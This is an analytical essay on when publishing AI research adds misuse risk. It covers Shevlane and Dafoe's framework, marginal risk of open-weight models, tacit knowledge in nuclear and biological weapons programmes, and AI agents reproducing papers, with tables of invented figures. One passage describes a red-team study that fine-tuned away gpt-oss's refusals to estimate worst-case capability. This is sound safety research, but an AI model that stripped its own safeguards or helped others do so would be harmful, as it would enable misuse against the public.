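Absorption capacity depends partly on receptiveness, meaning whether potential attackers will read and understand the research. A conference paper full of equations may help a ministry's machine-learning team but not its press office. Presentation also matters, because a clear tutorial reaches people who would have given up on the paper.

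Whether a publication gives an attacker something new also depends on how much of what the attacker needs is in it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call sufficiency. At one extreme, the publication contains everything necessary to do the harm. At the other, the reader must still invest heavily in equipment and further knowledge. A method for tailoring messages is closer to the second extreme for a government that has no data about its citizens and no computers to run a model on.

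The last factor is transferability, or how easily someone can turn defensive knowledge into a better attack. The researchers who built the fake-news generator Grover also built a detector for its articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many such articles. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering, so a paper written purely for defence can still help attackers.

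An actor's ability to use technical information can also improve after publication, as it did when an open-weight model provided the skill needed to turn Firefox's published security fixes into attacks.

### A formula for added risk

Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula, but their two conditions combine naturally into one. Take an actor that has some chance of applying a piece of knowledge once it has it. If a laboratory publishes the knowledge, that is also the actor's chance of gaining the capability. If the laboratory withholds it, the actor must first get the knowledge some other way, so its chance is the chance of getting it anyway multiplied by the chance of applying it. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the chance that publication makes the difference. For a whole class of similar actors:

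**added risk = number of actors × chance of applying the knowledge × (1 − chance of getting it anyway in the period) × harm**

Here "harm" means the average damage that one actor with the capability would do. The following table uses invented figures, covering one year, for a paper that describes a method in detail.

| Actor | Chance of applying it | Chance of getting it anyway | Chance that publication makes the difference |
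|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02 |
| Mid-sized state | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |
| Leading power | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 |

The hobbyist gains little because the paper is too hard to use, and so does the leading power, because its own scientists would almost certainly have found the method without it. The mid-sized state has engineers who can follow the paper but probably couldn't have written it, so publication has a roughly even chance of giving that state something new.

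The risk added by publication depends partly on how many actors of each type there are. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against "cherry-picking the most capable actors", which makes publication look harmless because those actors would have had the knowledge anyway. Suppose there are 5,000 hostile hobbyists, 20 hostile mid-sized states and three hostile leading powers. In expectation, publication then gives the capability to about 99 hobbyists, ten mid-sized states and 0.15 leading powers that would otherwise have lacked it. If a mid-sized state does 200 times as much harm as a hobbyist, the states account for most of the added risk, but if it does only five times as much, the hobbyists account for most of it.

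Harm should be measured in absolute terms, such as the number of people affected. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a paper that doubles the effect of a tiny propaganda operation may add less harm than one that slightly improves an operation aimed at a whole population.

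The formula can also overestimate the number of newly capable actors when a class contains very different actors, because those most likely to discover a method are usually the best at applying it. Take ten mid-sized states, three of which would find the method themselves and certainly use it. The other seven would not find it, but four of them could use it if they read the paper. The averages are the same as in the table, 0.70 and 0.30, so the formula predicts 4.9 newly capable states, but the true number is four. Treating these two groups as separate classes corrects the error, so it is better to ask about particular governments than about "states" in general.

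Nobody has reliable figures for most of these quantities, but some researchers estimate them separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a misuse scenario into steps and first estimates each step for an attacker without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. It then estimates the same steps for an attacker with language models, and the difference is the added risk. Even a rough version of this is useful, because two people who disagree about a paper can find out whether they differ on the attacker's skill, the available alternatives or the potential damage.

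### The Goldilocks zone

Shevlane and Dafoe use "Goldilocks zone" for the range of capability where publication matters most. Actors in this zone are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. In the table, the mid-sized state is in the zone, the hobbyist is below it, and the leading power is above it.

Which attackers gain from a publication depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's most capable scientists could have had the idea. Even the most capable attackers are unlikely to discover it independently, so they also gain from its publication. In the "script kiddie" case, named after beginners who run other people's hacking programs, the knowledge takes almost no skill to use, as with ready-made code that exploits a software flaw, so even attackers with little skill can benefit.

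One AI publication can contain several kinds of knowledge, each with its own zone. The next table applies the formula to three of them, again with invented figures. The first number in each cell is the chance of applying the item, and the second is the chance that the actor would not have got it anyway. The figures for code and weights are based on the paper describing the method already being public.

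| What the laboratory publishes | Hobbyist | Mid-sized state | Leading power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprising idea | 0.001 × 1.00 ≈ 0.00 | 0.20 × 0.98 ≈ 0.20 | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 |
| Code | 0.10 × 0.98 ≈ 0.10 | 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 | 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 |
| Model weights | 0.50 × 0.99 ≈ 0.50 | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 | 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 |

A strong idea is most useful to a capable actor that had come close to finding it. Code helps less capable actors more, because a capable team can write its own from the paper. Weights help anyone who can't afford to train the model, a group that grows with the cost of training.

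A laboratory that publishes its idea but keeps the weights reduces the risk from hobbyists and poorer states, but does almost nothing to stop a rich state that was missing only the idea. If a laboratory instead releases the weights of a model built entirely from familiar methods, a leading power learns little, but a mid-sized government's propaganda office may get exactly what it needs.

### When publication only saves the attacker time

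An attacker who would eventually have learned something can still benefit from learning it sooner. In that case, publication does harm by giving defenders less time to prepare.

Suppose a government's engineers would need 18 months to develop a persuasion method and start using it, but only four if a laboratory published the method today. Social media companies and exile organisations need ten months to learn to recognise the campaign and warn the people it targets. If they start work today, they will be ready eight months before the campaign begins if the laboratory withholds the method, but six months after it begins if the laboratory publishes. In those six months, a government that can approach 500 exiles a month would reach 3,000.

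The attacker gained 14 months, but the defenders lost only six because they did not need the other eight. If their defences had taken three months to build, they would have lost nothing. The example also assumes that the defenders already know what to prepare for. If they would start only after reading the paper or seeing the campaign, publishing is safer, because withholding leaves the exiles exposed for ten months instead of six.

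The formula misses all this if the period is too long. Over two years, the government's chance of getting the method anyway is 100 percent, so the formula gives an added risk of zero. Over one year, that chance is zero, so all of the risk appears to come from publication. Counting the months of exposure directly works better when an attacker is likely to catch up.

Epoch AI found that open models lag closed ones by four months, which gives a rough idea of how much time a company gains by keeping its weights private. The lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

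### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. In 2019 two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, and that OpenAI's partial release was therefore futile. Their release also removed some of the protection that delaying the full model might have given.

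Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision, along with the similar one that a paper adds little to the existing literature. They tell researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose ten laboratories have found the same hazardous method and each has a 23 percent chance of publishing it this year. For any one of them, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one of the other nine will publish (1 − 0.77⁹), so keeping quiet seems to prevent only a tenth of the harm. But if all ten publish for this reason, the method is certain to come out, whereas it would have stayed secret if all ten had kept quiet. Each laboratory's forecast about the others can be reasonable, but the outcome depends on the rule they all follow. Even if the rule is to keep quiet, a single laboratory can break it and make the method public, which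 is an instance of the unilateralist's curse.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the same trap for companies that count the systems they expect from competitors. Each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) compare this to a legal problem in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine. Some courts would hold every owner liable anyway.

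There is a serious case for a laboratory to consider what others will do when it decides whether to publish, because it controls only its own conduct. If a rival will certainly release the same method next month, withholding it for a year gives up the benefits of publication and protects people for only one month.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a related argument about developing models rather than publishing papers. An earlier version committed the company to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its reasoning is that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model,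 it has committed to delaying until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, largely accept this reasoning and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They note that the old policy had an escape clause for cases where a competitor was less careful, and that relying on it would have created an incentive to argue that the extra risk was small even when it wasn't. Researchers who want to publish have the same incentive to play down the risk their work adds.

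It is right to count other people's future publications when they do not depend on one's own decision and there is specific evidence that they are coming, such as a rival's announced release date. A general feeling that the idea is "in the air" is not enough. Even then, withholding usually gains a limited amount of time, which may or may not be worth having. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is the right one for a journal, a conference or an industry body, which sets a rule for many people, and for a laboratory whose likely rivals are similar laboratories making the same calculation about it.

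A company can combine the two approaches by attaching conditions. The OpenAI policy that Williams and colleagues examined allows the company to relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. A laboratory that wanted to publish a hazardous method because a rival had done so could accept the same conditions, for example by leaving out the details that the rival left out.

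### Comparing a release with existing tools

An attacker may also already have alternatives. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open-weight models by their "marginal risk", which is how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. An open model that repeats Wikipedia's facts about a pathogen adds little risk, even if the facts are alarming.

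Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that existed without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The study of disinformation, for instance, covered neither existing defences nor evidence of added risk. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but does not by itself show that open models increase it.

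They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts make them of a chosen person, and some of the models could run on a phone.

The low-risk verdict dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. The attack on South Korean banks with the help of a DeepSeek model came more than two years later. The framework allows for such changes, but anyone who relies on an old verdict should check whether it still holds, given what models can do now.

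The standard quickly became influential. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a "high-level consensus" that people should evaluate the risks of open AI models in this way. Later that year, OpenAI used it when deciding whether to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

An attacker can retrain a downloaded model, so tests of the version that OpenAI planned to release would have missed the worst case. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They trained away its refusals, improved its use of a web browser and gave it specialist biology data. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but could not have built one like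 it from scratch.

The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and o3 was below the level that OpenAI classed as high risk. It generally beat other open models in biology, though often by a small margin. On tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored about 3–5 points more than a DeepSeek model with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The researchers had not given the rival open models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

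*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users can later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says the added risk of open models over closed ones is still unclear.

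A tool can also exist without attackers having it. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which existing model is the most dangerous, or may find it hard to switch to that model. A government's propaganda office, for example, might never have heard of an obscure persuasion model but would notice one from a famous company. Two models with different strengths may also be more harmful together than either is alone. Releasing a second model can therefore add risk even if it is no more capable than the first.

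### Small steps that add up

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small increases can each pass the test. Suppose an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time with the tools of 2023, and a rule permits any release that raises the success rate by no more than two percentage points over the best tool already available. After twenty releases that each add the permitted two points, the attack succeeds 41 percent of the time.

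*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing each open-weight release with the previous one is a "slippery slope". The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps, and that if ten companies each add 1 percent to the risk every month, together they add 10 percent. It also argues that because there are so few leading developers, each must account for a large share of the total risk.

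A commenter showed that this last argument can fail. Suppose three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10 percent chance of making it safe by then. If the first such system decides the outcome, the chance of disaster is about 89 percent. With only two developers, it is about 86 percent. The third developer can say that it adds less than three percentage points, even though the total risk is terrible. The blog post's author accepted the correction. If anything, it strengthens the complaint against judging each developer only by the risk it adds.

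The obvious remedy is to compare every release with the same fixed starting point. In the example of the twenty releases, a limit of ten points above the 2023 level would stop the sixth release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about whether they compared their models with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available, and recommends that they state which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that if the starting point moves, total risk can rise undetected.

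A fixed starting point also has drawbacks. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that fixed standards provide consistency but could handicap development. Fixed standards can also forbid a release when blocking it would prevent little harm because an equally capable model is already public and attackers know about it.

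The two comparisons suit different decisions. Comparing a release with current tools helps a laboratory judge whether withholding it would stop anyone. Comparing it with a fixed date helps a regulator or an industry body judge whether the risk has grown too large and the rules need to change. Anthropic uses elements of both. One of its thresholds for biological weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. The company also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others have already done. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve.

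In the propaganda case, choosing a different baseline could reverse the answer. A new method for tailoring messages may look like a large advance over human writers and 2023 software, but only a small one over the open-weight models that the government's engineers can download today.

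## Whether written information is enough to build the capability

A publication adds risk only if its readers can apply it, and people who study weapons programmes often doubt that they can. By this reasoning, a weapon blueprint or a paper on training a persuasive model doesn't give its reader the capability it describes, just as a surgery textbook doesn't make its reader a surgeon. If that is generally true, most warnings about information hazards exaggerate the danger, and governments would do better to control materials, machines and trained people than to worry about what researchers publish.

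### Tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design

Readers often lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the historical record and the recollections of weapons designers, and concluded that such knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They argued that if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them later would partly have to reinvent them.

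Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the definitions this argument relies on. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and therefore "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means", such as documents and computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down and that may be impossible to write down.

As MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part of building the first atomic bomb to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

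The Los Alamos example is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had no finished design to copy. Its difficulties show how much skill the first bomb took, and a later team with good documents might need less. Other obstacles have nothing to do with knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists some of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including nuclear material, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

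### Aum Shinrikyo's two weapons programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make both biological and chemical weapons in the 1980s and 1990s. The biological programme failed, despite what Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, calls impressive resources and dedicated personnel. The chemical programme produced the nerve gas that killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000 in the cult's 1995 attack on Tokyo commuters.

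In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues used insiders' accounts to study the cult's production difficulties. When the first edition came out, Richard Danzig explained that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained person can make a chemical weapon by following the recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). On this account, written instructions were much more useful to the cult's chemists than to its biologists.

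Even the chemists made mistakes. According to Fox News, the report attributes their eventual success to persistence and observes that terrorists use time for trial and error. Lack of tacit knowledge may therefore delay a determined group without stopping it, since people acquire that knowledge through practice. One cult is thin evidence for a general rule, though, and NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that there are few cases of bioterrorism to study.

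### Trials with novices in biology

Researchers call the increase in what someone can do because of a particular tool or piece of information "uplift". To measure it, they give one group of novices an AI model and the internet, give a similar group the internet alone, and compare the results. The best-known early studies, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI in 2024, tested how well people could plan on paper and find information. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for people with AI. Studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare and usually very small or short.

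Hong, Kleinman and colleagues then ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training, but nobody taught them any techniques or told them which materials to use. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

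The main outcome was success in all three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) achieved it. The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The other results mostly lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, which is a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.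 Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

A trial that finds no significant difference is good evidence against an effect only if it would probably have detected that effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result still makes it unlikely that chatbots of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It provides little evidence about smaller effects and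 none about trained scientists or later models. The participants were also given a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up.

The trial partly supports and partly weakens the argument about tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show movements that are hard to describe in text. AI models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not recognise such mistakes. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. Experts had expected that task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, so some knowledge thought to be tacit may be available to anyone with a laboratory and access to online videos.

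AI helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology questions and coding exercises, and both groups again had the internet. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and over 17 percent with it. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, where the AI group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582, a difference small enough to be chance. The two trials used different tasks, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared directly, but the contrast roughly fits the tacit knowledge argument, since text from a chatbot is most useful when the task itself consists of text.

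Models have improved since the laboratory trial. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three of its new models as "High" in biological risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), a level that o3, one of the models in the trial, had not reached. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested how well models reason about laboratory procedures and modify them. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2 percent, and the others scored between 34.1 and 47.1 percent. Claude Opus 5 would reach about 75 percent if somebody always picked the best of ten attempts, but a novice lacks the judgement to do that. Neither document measures what a person with one of these models can do in a laboratory.

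### Why AI know-how is easier to pass on

Building an AI system is mostly computer work, and much of the know-how is code. An engineer can email a colleague an exact copy of a working program, unlike a biologist's feel for a healthy cell culture. Practice is also easier than it was for Aum's chemists. A faulty program often fails within minutes and prints an error message, and its user can correct it and try again in private without ordering more supplies.

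Still, a written description often leaves out something important, even in machine learning. One researcher tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers without using the original code, and succeeded with 162 of them, or 64 percent. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites that effort along with other studies that attribute failures to missing code, missing data and vague accounts of the experiments. Rescuing one of the largest training runs when it goes wrong takes about as much tacit knowledge as keeping cells alive, and that knowledge is especially hard to gain because an engineer needs ten thousand chips to practise on.

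A paper can explain how to train a large model, but the reader still needs the chips. GPT-3's training run took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. If an H100, a common AI chip from NVIDIA, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, repeating that run would take about 218,000 chip-hours and cost about $440,000, before any failed runs, data or salaries. That is too expensive for a hobbyist but a small sum for a government ministry, though the best models of 2026 take far more computing power to train than GPT-3 did. Fine-tuning an open-weight model avoids most of this cost.

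Data can be harder to obtain than chips. A paper may explain exactly how to train a model on records of which messages persuaded which people, but a reader without such records must collect them or find a substitute.

### AI agents that rebuild published research

Using a paper now takes less skill, because AI agents can do some of the work. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it, reading the errors and trying again. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, tacit knowledge is held by people. An agent has learned some of an engineer's habits from its training, so some of the knowledge that a government once had to hire people for may now be available by downloading a model.

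*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set an early baseline by asking AI agents to rebuild the experiments in 20 machine learning papers from scratch, without looking at the authors' code. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 items for grading. The best agent earned 21.0 percent of the credit. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning earned 41.4 percent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 earned 26.6 percent.

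LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page now lists a score of 63.5 percent for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The page doesn't show whether that score comes from the full test or from an easier version that grades only the code. o1 had already scored 43.4 percent on the easier version, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

RECLAIM is stricter because the agent must obtain a paper's main numerical result. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from a 2025 conference and grouped them by what the authors had released.

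| What the authors released | Papers the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Withholding code seems to make the agent's job harder, though papers without code may differ from the rest in other ways. The figures probably understate what agents could do by late 2026, because the study left out the strongest models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best overall results, and it is an open-weight model, so no company could stop a hostile government from using it.

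Many of the failures look avoidable. Unsuccessful agents used on average only 29 percent of their computing budget before giving up or wrongly declaring success. Their most common mistake was writing out the whole method without checking any part against the numbers in the paper. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a workflow that requires an agent to keep records and pass a series of checks before it can call a result reproduced. All twelve test runs passed. This suggests that careful instructions can prevent some of these careless mistakes, though the test was small and relied on the designers' own checks.

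A lack of chips was rarely the problem in RECLAIM either. Salunkhe and colleagues allowed at most 96 hours on an H100 for any paper, which costs $192 at their price of $2 an hour. They picked the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's main claim, so this isn't evidence about training a leading model. But for research on the scale of these experiments, the need for computing power offers no protection against misuse.

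Agents have more trouble in fields outside machine learning, where they must also operate specialised scientific software. *PRBench* (2026) tested them on 30 physics papers in March, and the best agent scored 34 percent but reproduced no paper from start to finish. In October, UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested agents on 93 papers from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 percent in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 papers, and no agent fully reproduced any of 71 others.

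The usefulness of a partial result depends on who receives it. Someone with no technical training can do little with three-fifths of a system, but a competent engineer may be able to finish it in a fraction of the time it would take to start from scratch. For now, agents may therefore help a state with a few good engineers more than they help a lone amateur.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has also estimated how well its agents do its researchers' everyday work, which is less artificial than a benchmark. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates from November. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers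 may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may explain only part of the increase.

Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Their success at monitoring weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, because monitoring requires telling harmless warning signs from serious ones, which engineers used to learn only on the job.

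The agents also had help from experts at one of the world's best AI laboratories. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. A ministry's staff might not notice that an agent had gone wrong, let alone know how to correct it.

This help also costs money. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Rebuilding one paper should cost far less than a year of research at that rate. But running a whole research programme with agents takes a lot of computing power, both for the agents and for the experiments, and OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

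Agents are weaker at deciding what is worth trying. The evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A good paper fills this gap by describing an approach, showing that it works and giving results that an agent can compare with its own. An agent may therefore be able to implement a published persuasion method that it could never have thought of itself.

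### How agents change who gains from a publication

AI agents extend Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone to less skilled people, who could not have discovered a method but can now apply it. The table below starts from the earlier invented figures for a detailed paper, and again multiplies the chance that someone applies the knowledge by the chance that they would not have got it anyway.

| Actor | No agents | Agents can apply the paper | Agents can also discover the method |
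|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0.02 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02 | 0.15 × 0.99 ≈ 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.95 ≈ 0.14 |
| Mid-sized state | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 | 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 |
| Leading power | 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 | 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 | 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 |

The hobbyist's new 15 percent chance of applying the paper matches the best RECLAIM result for papers without code. With 5,000 hostile hobbyists, the expected number who gain the capability because of the publication rises from 99 to about 740. With 20 hostile mid-sized states, the expected number rises only from about 10 to about 13, because most of their engineers could already follow the paper.

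The last column is more speculative, but OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a state's AI agents can discover the method themselves, the state is more dangerous, but publishing the paper makes less difference to what it can do, because withholding the paper would no longer keep the method from it for long. Hobbyists who can't afford the computing power for such a search still gain almost as much from the paper as before.

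These figures cover only the step from a paper to working software. A government would still need data, computers and staff to use a persuasion program on a whole population.

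## When learning that something is possible is enough

News that somebody has succeeded at something can be an idea hazard by itself. People who hear it know that a long and expensive search can succeed, and they often get a hint about where to look.

### What it is worth to know that a search can succeed

Suppose a government is considering a project that would cost $20 million and be worth $60 million to the government if it succeeded. Its advisers think there is a 30 percent chance that the project is possible and, if it is, a 60 percent chance that their engineers will succeed. The overall chance of success is 18 percent (0.30 × 0.60), so the expected return is $10.8 million. This is $9.2 million less than the cost, so the government turns the project down.

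Then a foreign company announces that it has done the same thing. The advisers' estimate rises from 30 percent to 100 percent, the overall chance of success rises to 60 percent, and the expected return rises to $36 million. The project is now worth $16 million more than it costs, although the engineers have learned no technical details.

A hint about the method makes the project even more attractive. If the $20 million would pay for trying ten approaches at $2 million each, and the announcement shows that the right one is one of three, the cost falls to $6 million and the expected gain rises to $30 million.

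The same news would not change every government's decision. If the advisers had already been 90 percent sure that the goal was achievable, the expected return would have been $32.4 million and the government would have paid for the project anyway. If the engineers had only a 10 percent chance of reaching an achievable goal, the expected return would be $6 million and the government should still decline to fund it. News of success matters most to actors with good engineers who had doubted that the goal was achievable. This Goldilocks zone differs slightly from the one for a detailed paper, because the actor must be able to find the method without help.

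### The atomic bomb

After chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, physicists in several countries realised it might make a bomb possible. They published nearly a hundred papers on fission in 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their results from Germany, and in 1940 American physicists arranged for journals to hold back papers on the subject.

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942 Flyorov, then serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing else about fission in the American and British journals. The best-known people in the field had stopped publishing on it. Flyorov concluded that their work had become secret because their governments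 wanted a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

The silence was informative because it was sudden and the field had been so busy. If physicists before the war had published only two fission papers a year, nobody would have noticed when they stopped. Flyorov could tell from the silence that well-informed people thought a bomb was worth attempting, but not that they would succeed. So in the example above, the advisers' estimate would have risen from 30 percent, but not to 100.

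The effect of Flyorov's letter is hard to judge because Soviet spies had already obtained a secret British report from 1941 that judged a bomb feasible. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. Although the episode is good evidence that suppression can reveal an idea, it does little to show that this particular suppression led to the Soviet bomb.

The American silence gave away an idea hazard, but it still protected some of the details, which were a data hazard. Enrico Fermi found in 1940 that very pure graphite would be suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish the measurement. German physicists tested less pure graphite and got a discouraging result. Partly for that reason and partly because of cost, they relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

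The bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 showed that an atomic bomb was possible. British intelligence was then holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recording their conversations. Werner Heisenberg at first doubted that the weapon was atomic, and his first estimate of how much uranium it needed was far too high. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture with a roughly correct estimate. Newspapers had printed a few facts about the bomb in the meantime, but no design. Heisenberg had known the relevant physics for years, but he seems to have worked on the problem properly because he was now certain it had an answer.

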